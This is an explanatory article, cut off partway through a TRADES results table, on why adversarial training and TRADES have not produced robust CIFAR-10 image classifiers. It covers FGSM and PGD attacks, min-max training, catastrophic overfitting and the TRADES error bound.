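# Why adversarial training and TRADES have not produced robust CIFAR-10 classifiers

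## What does it mean for a CIFAR-10 classifier to be robust?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and they make few mistakes on ordinary photographs. But someone who knows a network's inner workings can easily make it misclassify a picture it previously got right, by changing the colours too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust to the extent that such alterations leave its answers unchanged.

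The best-known defence is adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave it the form that most later work follows, in which developers train the network on pictures altered to fool it instead of the originals. TRADES, a method from 2019, keeps the originals and adds a penalty for answers that change under attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, each method raised the share of pictures that a network gets right under attack from about zero to roughly half. Later work has raised that share further, but it remains below the share that networks get right without an attack. Researchers still disagree about why progress has been so slow, and much of the disagreement is about what the test measures.

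### The images and the classifier

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled CIFAR-10 from a much larger collection called 80 million tiny images. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten equally large classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap. An SUV counts as an automobile, only big trucks count as trucks, and pickups appear in neither class. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so that to a computer the whole picture is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. (Researchers often divide these by 255, which is why fractions such as 8/255 turn up everywhere in this literature.)

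A classifier is a function f that takes such a list x and returns one of the ten labels. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class and picking the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's parameters, often many millions of adjustable numbers, written together as θ. Training the network requires a loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the network is on an image x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

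Training uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Developers repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss across the training set. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the 3,072 numbers in the image, and adjust those numbers slightly to raise the loss. Almost every attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers is some version of this method.

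A network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. It doesn't measure how the network classifies slightly altered versions of those images, and for a long time few people thought to check.

### What the attacker may do

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They expected tiny changes not to matter, since such changes do not turn one object into another. But for every network and sample they tried, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original by eye and that the network misclassified. Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network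 was still right about half the time under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Changes designed for the network, with about one-sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation, reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled a second network trained on entirely different images, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Szegedy and colleagues asked how small a successful change can be. Later work mostly fixes the permitted size in advance and counts how many images the classifier still labels correctly under attack. This requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the threat model used for the public leaderboard of the same name. The attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its gradients (a "white-box"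 setting), and may add to the image any change δ whose size does not exceed a perturbation budget ε.

Researchers commonly measure the size of a change to an image in two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one of the image's 3,072 values. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136, and every other value can change by up to the same amount at once, independently of the rest. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. This allows every value to move by a little over 2 steps out of 255, or a single value to move by half its range if the others stay fixed. Most work on CIFAR-10, and nearly all the scores people quote, use the ℓ∞ budget.

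The budget is kept small because the correct label should stay the same throughout the permitted region. If no permitted change can turn a picture of a frog into a picture of something else, a classifier that changes its answer has clearly made a mistake. Croce and colleagues consider withstanding small ℓ∞ changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because a classifier could withstand them and still fail on a rotated or recoloured image.

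Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. There are too many changes to check one by one. At 8/255, most values in an image can take 17 whole-number levels, which gives roughly 10 to the power 3,780 permitted versions of a single image. A general shortcut is unlikely, since Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard (believed to be intractable as size grows) even for networks with one layer. Researchers instead attack each image as hard as they can and count the images that the classifier still gets right. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed where theirs failed. Other methods prove a lower bound, but it often falls well below the true figure, and the leaderboard does not use them.

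### Two attacks

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each component, +1 or −1. Each value in the image then moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear throughout the permitted region, this would be the best possible attack, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so moving one value by the full budget doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The attack requires one gradient calculation.

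For a real network the loss is not flat. A slope measured at the original image may have reversed by the time a value has moved 8 levels. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many short steps and measuring the slopes afresh at each one. In the version that Mądry and colleagues use, the update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region if a step has carried it outside. (The name says "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Under the ℓ∞ limit the projection is trivial: any value that has overshot goes back to the nearest permitted one.

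Suppose one value in an image starts at 128. PGD first moves it to a random point inside the budget, such as 133. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks against 7 steps of size 2, so if the slope is positive, the value moves to 135 and then to 137, which the projection cuts back to 136, the budget's upper limit. The other 3,071 values are moving too, which can change the sign of the slope by the next step. If it does, the value drops to 134. After the last step, the attacker submits the finished image to the classifier. Random starts matter because they can lead to different finished images, and an attacker with enough time can run the whole procedure repeatedly and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

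### How small changes add up

It is not obvious why a change of 8 levels in 255 should have any effect at all. Goodfellow and colleagues answered with a piece of arithmetic that applies to the simplest sort of classifier, one whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. Take 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and input values between 0 and 1. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change shifts the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, which is negligible. But all of the shifts point the same way, and together they come to

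3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

For a two-class classifier that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a score of 0.9 means 71% confidence in the first class. Lowering the score by 0.96 makes it negative, so the classifier picks the second class, even though no pixel has visibly changed.

Random changes of the same size have much less effect. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. The ratio is the square root of 3,072, the number of values in the image, so it grows with image size. A network can therefore tolerate heavy noise and still misclassify an image after an invisible change, because random noise almost never lines up with the weights, while an attacker chooses a change that does.

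It is less clear how far this carries over to deep networks, because a weighted sum is a crude model of one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave in a nearly linear way because developers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Their evidence was that FGSM, which treats the loss as linear, worked so well. On a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, it drove one network to an error rate of 87.15%, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. (Their budget was 0.1 in rescaled units, so the figure does not compare directly with results at 8/255.) They also saw grounds for hope, because a large enough deep network can in principle represent any function, including one that holds its score constant around each training image and still gives different images different labels. A linear classifier cannot do this. But training may never find such a function,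 and ordinary training does not optimize for one.

### The starting point, and what counts as failure

Ordinary training does not produce a robust classifier. RobustBench includes, for reference, a network trained in the usual way on unaltered images. Its accuracy is 94.78% on clean images but 0.0% under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that the leaderboard uses. Random guessing would score 10%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats this gap between clean and robust accuracy as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and proposes robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance.

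Compared with zero accuracy under attack, adversarial training and TRADES are successes, and most other proposed defences did worse. But they fall short of two higher standards, the same network's clean accuracy and human performance. The leading RobustBench entry in April 2026 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and was trained with the TRADES loss. It classifies 93.68% of the test images correctly when they are unaltered and 73.71% under attack, a loss of almost 2,000 images out of 10,000. The same paper puts human accuracy on attacked images at around 90%, based on a small study. Here, "not robust" describes a classifier that resists most attacks within the budget but still loses about one image in five to changes that ought not to matter.

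CIFAR-10 classifiers have little practical need for protection, and the researchers who work on them say so. Bartoldson and colleagues call the dataset a "toy". These researchers are concerned about what the failure implies for other systems. If a decade of effort cannot secure a classifier that sorts tiny images into ten classes, securing foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, may be impractical or impossible. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) similarly calls the problem a warm-up for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It argues that both problems require a system to behave well over a space of inputs far too large to check.

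This argument by analogy could break down. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider the objection that language models pose an easier problem in one respect. A classifier must answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a chatbot should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the context. They are not persuaded, because a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard even to define what the model must never do. They argue for studying small problems because progress is easier to measure. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's limits are exact and an attack succeeds if it causes a wrong label, so researchers can tell whether a defence has worked. They often cannot tell with chatbots, where the problem is less clearly defined, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of solving it if the field cannot make progress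 on CIFAR-10.

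## How does Madry et al.'s adversarial training work, and how far did it get?

Ordinary training tries to minimize the average loss on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues required the loss to stay small even after an attacker had made the worst permitted change to every image. Before 2017, developers had been adding FGSM images to their training sets. Mądry and colleagues instead first stated what a robust network would have to achieve, then asked which attack and training procedure came closest to achieving it.

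### The min-max objective

Written out, the goal is to find

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of permitted changes (on CIFAR-10, every δ whose values all lie within 8 levels of zero), and E is the average over the images and labels the classifier might be given. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. FGSM attempts the inner maximization in one step, and training on FGSM images solves the whole problem only if the loss is linear within the budget.

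The objective is attractive because a low enough loss guarantees robustness on a given picture. With cross-entropy, a loss below ln 2, about 0.69, means that the network gives the correct class a probability above one half, so no other class can be more probable. If the loss stays below that threshold under the worst permitted change, no permitted change to the picture can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one.

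However, developers cannot compute the average or the maximum, so the guarantee depends on how well they approximate both. They average over 50,000 training images instead of all possible images, and low loss on the training images turned out to carry over poorly to new ones. They also replace the maximum with the highest loss PGD finds, which may be lower than the true maximum.

### One training step

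Training repeats the following step many thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of training images, for instance 128 of them.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and attack each image with seven steps of PGD from a random start.
3. At each altered image, with the original correct label, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters.
4. Average these gradients over the batch and move the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss.

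Training practically never repeats an altered picture, because each time an image comes up, PGD starts from a new random point and attacks a network whose parameters have changed. Mądry and colleagues therefore saw no benefit in running PGD several times per image within one step. The main drawback is the extra computation. An ordinary training step needs one gradient calculation per image, while a step of adversarial training needs eight: seven for the attack and one for the parameters.

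### Why the gradient at the attacked image should be enough

Training is meant to lower the loss at the worst permitted change to an image. Which change is worst depends on the model's parameters, so it may shift when training updates them, but the procedure treats the altered image as fixed when it computes the gradient.

Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, says when this is legitimate. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ. If a single change δ* attains the maximum, and the loss varies smoothly with the parameters, then

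∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The procedure computes the right-hand side. After a tiny shift in the parameters, the worst change to the image either stays the same or moves slightly near a maximum of the loss, where a small move barely alters the loss. In both cases, its movement can be left out of the calculation.

Training real networks breaks the theorem's conditions. Most networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the loss has kinks where its slope jumps. Madry et al. argued that the kinks take up no volume, so training should practically never land on one. PGD also stops at local maxima, which need not be the highest points in the region. They replied that a local maximum is still the highest point of some smaller region around it, so the training step makes progress against that particular attack. This is weaker than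 what the objective requires, because the loss could meanwhile rise at another, worse change to the image.

Madry et al. claim in an appendix corollary that when several changes to the input tie for the highest loss, the gradient at any one of them gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed that this is false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). One of them, Volkan Cevher, gives a one-line counterexample in his lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023). Let θ be a single number, let the attacker choose δ between −1 and 1, and let the loss be θδ. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so they all tie. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so training moves θ below zero and raises |θ| from its minimum. Madry et al. show that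 the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and conclude that it must fall in the opposite direction, but in this example it rises in both directions.

The evidence suggests that this error does not explain why robustness stalled. Latorre and colleagues built a corrected method that uses several maximizers to find a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. With this method, robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training and was more stable. Yet on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization (a standard component that rescales a network's internal signals), uncorrected PGD training still did better, and they say current theory cannot explain why. Cevher tells his students that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

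### Does PGD find the worst change?

The method depends on PGD getting close to the maximum loss within the permitted region. The loss has many local maxima there, and PGD run from a single starting point could easily end at a low one. Earlier researchers had concluded that this inner maximization problem was intractable and used linear approximations instead.

To test this, Mądry and colleagues took individual test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the permitted region around each, and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, for both normally and adversarially trained networks, though they were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. The runs reached different maxima. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the region, in directions nearly at right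 angles to one another. The loss dipped along a straight line between two end points, but stayed well above its value at a random point.

Because 100,000 PGD runs all reached about the same loss, Madry et al. inferred that another gradient-based method was unlikely to reach a much higher one, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand other gradient-based attacks too. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher only has to be secure against attackers with realistic computing power.

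Madry et al. called the claim a conjecture and admitted that isolated higher peaks might exist. A hundred thousand random starts is not many in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If the starting points that lead to a higher peak fill one millionth of the region, that many starts will miss it about nine times out of ten. An attacker who chooses starting points more cleverly might find it.

The experiment also measured cross-entropy, but an attacker wants a wrong label, and a higher loss does not always produce one. Cevher gives the example of a picture of a dog and four possible classes. One altered version gets probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, so the network misclassifies it, with a loss of about 0.71. Another gets 0.26 for dog and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the other classes. Its loss is higher, about 1.35, but the network still classifies it as a dog. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy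 would select the second version and fail.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the shortcomings of adversarial training to this substitution of one loss for another. The alternative in Cevher's lecture runs a separate attack for each wrong class, raising that class's score relative to the correct one, and trains on the most successful result. This improves peak robustness only slightly. With ten attack steps, the best network from this method kept 44.32% accuracy under a stronger variant of PGD, against 44.36% for ordinary PGD training. Doubling the steps raised the new method's accuracy to 45.27%. The new method lost less accuracy by the end of training, but a poor choice of loss inside the attack evidently explains very little of the gap between robust and clean accuracy.

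### The need for larger networks

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem could have a high loss if no setting of the network's parameters classifies every permitted version of every image correctly. Mądry and colleagues argued that small networks run this risk. For example, a straight line may separate two sets of points, but if each point is expanded into a small square to represent the changes an attacker may make, the line may cut through some of the squares. The boundary then has to bend around them, which requires a network with more capacity, meaning roughly more parameters.

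On MNIST, Madry et al. began with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The small networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image. An attacker can't change the output of a network that ignores its input. If such a network assigns each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth, its loss is always ln 10, about 2.3. When a small network can't use the image to get its loss under attack below that level, training reaches a lower loss by making the network ignore the image.

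On CIFAR-10, Madry et al. compared a standard ResNet, a common type of image network, with a version whose layers were ten times wider. They trained each network in three ways. The table shows accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with an attack budget of 8 levels.

| Network | Training images | Unaltered | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
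| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Widening every layer tenfold multiplies the number of parameters by roughly a hundred, because the number of weights between two layers grows with the product of their widths. With PGD training, this raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under the 20-step attack by only 2.1 points. Capacity clearly matters, and it determines whether the smallest networks learn at all. But a hundredfold increase would probably have improved robustness more if capacity were the main obstacle on CIFAR-10.

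### The CIFAR-10 result and the forecast

The wide network with PGD training became the reference point for later work. It correctly classifies 87.3% of unaltered test images, 50.0% under the 7-step attack it trained against, and 45.8% under 20 steps of the same size. The drop of about four points means that seven steps often fail to find the worst change, in both training and testing. Other researchers later tested the network with stronger attacks and measured slightly lower accuracy.

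An attacker without access to the network does worse. The network's accuracy was 64.2% when Mądry and colleagues made the altered images on an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, almost as high as on clean images, when they used a copy with ordinary training.

The 45.8% accuracy under attack was a large advance over the 3.5% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training, and no earlier defence had matched it against such a broad set of attacks. Mądry and colleagues still called the result "far from satisfactory". They expected larger networks and stronger training attacks to close the gap, and concluded that "further exploring this direction will lead to adversarially robust networks for this dataset".

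### Why MNIST looked nearly solved

This optimism came partly from results on MNIST, where the best network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 PGD steps and 20 random restarts. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 levels out of 255, which is more than nine times the CIFAR-10 budget.

The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to look inside. Its first layer had 32 filters, of which it used only three, and each of the three had a single weight that was not zero. Such a filter doesn't detect edges or strokes. It copies the image, rescales it and subtracts a constant, after which the ReLU unit sets everything negative to zero:

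output = ReLU(αx − β)

This is a threshold. For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. A black pixel has the value 0, and the attacker can raise it to at most 0.3, so the output stays at zero and the attack on that pixel has no effect. A white pixel starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0.7, so it stays above the threshold. Most pixels in MNIST digits are close to black or white, and for those the first layer removes much of the attack before it reaches the rest of the network.

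Mądry and colleagues do not discuss whether CIFAR-10 networks could also threshold their inputs, but it is hard to see how they could. The colour values in a photograph are spread over the whole range, so many will fall within 8 levels of any threshold, and the attacker can push those across. A threshold would also erase the shading and texture that distinguish a cat from a dog, whereas a digit is still legible in pure black and white. Success on MNIST was therefore weak evidence that the same training method would work on photographs.

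Even on MNIST, the thresholds did not fully explain the network's robustness. The network also became less likely to predict certain classes, perhaps because those are easier to attack. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image.

### One-step training and its collapse

Training against FGSM takes less compute than training against PGD, because it needs two gradient calculations per image rather than eight. But it can fail, as the FGSM rows in the table show. The wide network trained this way got 95.1% of FGSM images right, more than it got right without any attack, but none under PGD. Mądry and colleagues think this happens because FGSM produces a narrow range of adversarial images and the network learns to handle only those.

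FGSM relies on the loss rising linearly, so it overshoots where the slope reverses within the perturbation budget. Training on FGSM images can therefore lower the training loss either by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface so that the single step lands where the loss is low. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a few images on which the attack lowers the loss appear before the network loses its robustness.

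Accuracy under PGD then suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed one such collapse by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the parameters stayed robust throughout. Along the straight path from this average to the collapsed network, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, although about three quarters of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss changes so little, gradient descent does almost nothing to restore the robustness.

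Wong and colleagues popularized the remedy of starting from a random point within the budget before taking the single step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) explained why this helps in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. A value that starts 5 levels below the original and then steps up by 8 ends only 3 levels above it, so the random start makes the average change smaller, and the straight-line assumption is more accurate over shorter distances. This implies that the remedy should fail for larger budgets, and it does. At 16/255, random-start training reached 22.24% under PGD, against 30.65% for training with 10-step PGD. Even at the usual budget, the random start may only delay the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that it postponed the collapse from about the 20th pass through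 the training data to the 70th.

Random starts remain in use, mostly in modified form. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared about twenty fast methods on the same network, without extra data. The original random-start method averaged 43.09% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points across three runs. Its successor N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise and does not cut the result back to the budget, averaged 47.77% and varied by only 0.41 points. Multi-step PGD training with averaged parameters scored 50.49%, but took 117 minutes instead of 32. These scores don't show some of the instability, because the benchmark keeps the best version of each network from any point in training. Even plain FGSM training, which collapses after about 20 of the 100 passes, scores 37.28% this way.

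One-step training can still collapse. In Pan's *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a control recipe that combined a noisy start, an FGSM step and a penalty for unstable outputs collapsed in one run out of three. Pan proposes a different repair, which resets the network to the running average of its weights whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops sharply. This does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well. It did prevent collapse in all four attempts when added to a stronger one-step method that had collapsed in half its runs, though Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The repaired networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, practically the same as multi-step training with averaging. Preventing collapse therefore reduces the computation needed for adversarial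 training, but leaves robust accuracy at about 50%.

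## What does TRADES change, and what did it gain?

TRADES is an attempt to improve on adversarial training by changing the loss. Mądry and colleagues trained their networks only on attacked images, and the networks learned to classify unaltered images as a by-product. TRADES trains on the unaltered images directly and adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. The weight of that penalty determines how much accuracy on unaltered images developers give up for robustness.

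### Natural error and boundary error

The method comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who began by splitting a classifier's failures under attack into two groups. Their theory covers two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes a single score f(x) and answers +1 if the score is positive, so it is right when f(x)·y is above zero. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is exactly zero. They define three errors:

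- The natural error, N(f), is the probability that the classifier gets an unaltered input wrong.
- The boundary error, B(f), is the probability that it gets the unaltered input right but some change within the budget takes the input to the decision boundary or across it.
- The robust error, R(f), is the probability that it gets at least one permitted version of the input wrong, counting the unaltered one.

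An input that adds to the robust error is either wrong from the start, or right and within reach of the boundary. It cannot be both, so the probabilities add up:

R(f) = N(f) + B(f)

This split is true by definition, and it also holds for ten classes, where the boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. For Mądry and colleagues' wide network under 20 steps of PGD, the natural error is 12.7% and the boundary error is 41.5%. For the network that led RobustBench in April 2026, the figures are 6.3% and 20.0%. The attacks differ, but in both cases about three quarters of the failures are images that the network classifies correctly until the attack alters them.

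The split matters because reducing one error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues show this with points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. They cut the line into strips as wide as the budget ε and give the strips alternating labels. If ε is 0.1, points between 0 and 0.1 are negative, points between 0.1 and 0.2 are positive, and so on. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has a natural error of zero. But every point is within 0.1 of a neighbouring strip, so an attacker can push it across a boundary, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on about half of them. It has no boundary to cross, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest robust error possible here.

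In this example, an attacker who pushes a point into the next strip also changes its correct label. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is meant to be too small to do that. The example therefore proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they must conflict on photographs.

### A bound on the robust error

Training cannot minimize either error directly, because an error count jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient gives no direction for improvement. Training instead minimizes a smoother surrogate loss φ applied to f(x)·y, such as the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), which is zero for a confident correct answer and grows steadily as the answer gets worse.

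Zhang and colleagues require the surrogate to be "classification-calibrated". This means that wherever one label is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign always has a higher expected loss than the best score. Without this property, a network could minimize the surrogate and still give the less likely answer. They also require φ to be non-negative and at least 1 at zero. Their Theorem 3.1 then holds for any data, any classifier and any positive λ:

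R(f) − N₀ ≤ ψ⁻¹(C(f) − C₀) + E[ max over x′ of φ(f(x′)·f(x)/λ) ]

Here N₀ is the lowest natural error any classifier could reach on the data, C(f) is the average surrogate loss on unaltered inputs, C₀ is its lowest possible value, and x′ ranges over the permitted versions of x. The function ψ depends on the surrogate and converts excess error into excess loss. For the hinge loss, it leaves its input unchanged. The robust error exceeds N₀ by at most the sum of two terms, which measure how badly the classifier fits the labels and how far an attacker can shift its answers.

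The proof bounds the two errors separately. For the natural error, it uses a 2006 result by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, which bounds excess error in terms of excess surrogate loss. For the boundary error, it drops the condition that the original answer is correct. This leaves the probability that an attacker can change the answer at all, which is at least as large as the boundary error. When the answer changes, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so their product is negative and φ is at least 1. The average of φ is therefore at least that probability.

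With the hinge loss and λ = 1, the penalty on an input that scores 2 depends on how far an attacker can lower that score. If the attacker can push it to −1, the product of the two scores is −2 and the penalty is 3. If the attacker can only reduce it to 0.1, the product is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.8, even though the predicted class is unchanged. The penalty is zero if the attacker can't get the score below 0.5. Minimizing the penalty therefore moves the decision boundary some distance beyond the attacker's reach.

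Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight: for any amount of excess error, the two sides of the inequality are almost equal for some data distribution, classifier and λ. A uniformly smaller bound is therefore impossible without assumptions about the data. Their proof constructs a case with only two possible inputs and a classifier that answers "negative" to both, when "positive" would be at least as good. This classifier has no decision boundary, so all of its excess error is natural error. The excess error of CIFAR-10 networks is mostly boundary error, and the theorem does not show that the bound is close for them.

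Zhang and colleagues also tested the bound on MNIST, with networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 3. For four values of λ, the two sides of the bound differed by about 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. But the networks' robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

### From the bound to a training loss

The theorem suggests minimizing the two terms on the right-hand side. Zhang and colleagues made several simplifications to turn this into something they could train. They dropped ψ⁻¹ and relied on λ to compensate, replaced the two-class surrogate with a loss for ten classes, and moved λ outside the penalty, where 1/λ acts as a weight. The usual form, which *SORA* (2026) restates, is

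min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + (1/λ) · max over δ ∈ S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ]

L is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image, and p(x) is the network's list of ten class probabilities. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over classes k of pₖ · ln(pₖ/qₖ)

It is zero when the two predictions agree exactly and positive otherwise. (The original paper writes the penalty as a cross-entropy between the two predictions. This differs from the divergence by an amount that depends only on the clean prediction, so the attack is the same.)

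Suppose a network assigns a picture of a frog a probability of 90% for frog and 10% for cat, and an attack shifts these to 60% and 40%. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With a weight of 6, the penalty is 1.36, more than twelve times the clean loss, even though the network still classifies the picture as a frog both times.

Zhang and colleagues object that Mądry and colleagues' objective combines both errors in one number. This gives developers no way to decide how much each error should count. That objective is also an upper bound on robust error, but it may be a loose one. These weaknesses don't guarantee that TRADES will work better. Its simplifications break the link to the theorem, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so TRADES has to be judged by its results.

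### One training step of TRADES

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set the budget to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly under 8/255. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 training images and compute the network's prediction for each.
2. Make a copy of each image and add random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every value.
3. Take ten PGD steps of size 0.007 from the noisy copy, each in the direction that increases the divergence from the original prediction, with the usual projection back into the budget.
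4. Compute the clean loss on the original image and add the divergence between the two predictions, multiplied by 1/λ.
5. Update the parameters to lower this sum, averaged over the batch.

The noise is about a quarter of one colour level, far too small to affect the prediction noticeably, but the attack cannot start without it. At the original image, the two predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore also zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Adding the noise makes the gradient slightly different from zero, which is enough because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Mądry and colleagues' attack does not have this problem, since the loss against the true label normally has a nonzero gradient at the original image.

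PGD in adversarial training moves the prediction away from the correct label, whereas the TRADES attack never uses the label and moves the prediction away from the network's answer on the original image. When that answer is correct, the two attacks usually push in similar directions. But if the network mistakes a cat for a dog, PGD makes "cat" even less likely, while the TRADES attack makes "dog" less likely and may correct the mistake. The TRADES penalty then trains the network to keep answering "dog". This follows from the step in the proof that dropped the requirement that the original answer be correct. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library, lists the TRADES attack separately from ordinary PGD, under the name TPGD.

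The penalty needs no labels, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. This became important once they began looking for more training data.

### How much clean accuracy the penalty costs

Zhang and colleagues trained several copies of ResNet-18, a network of moderate size, each with a different weight on the penalty. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD. The boundary error in the table is the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy under attack.

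| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1.0 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
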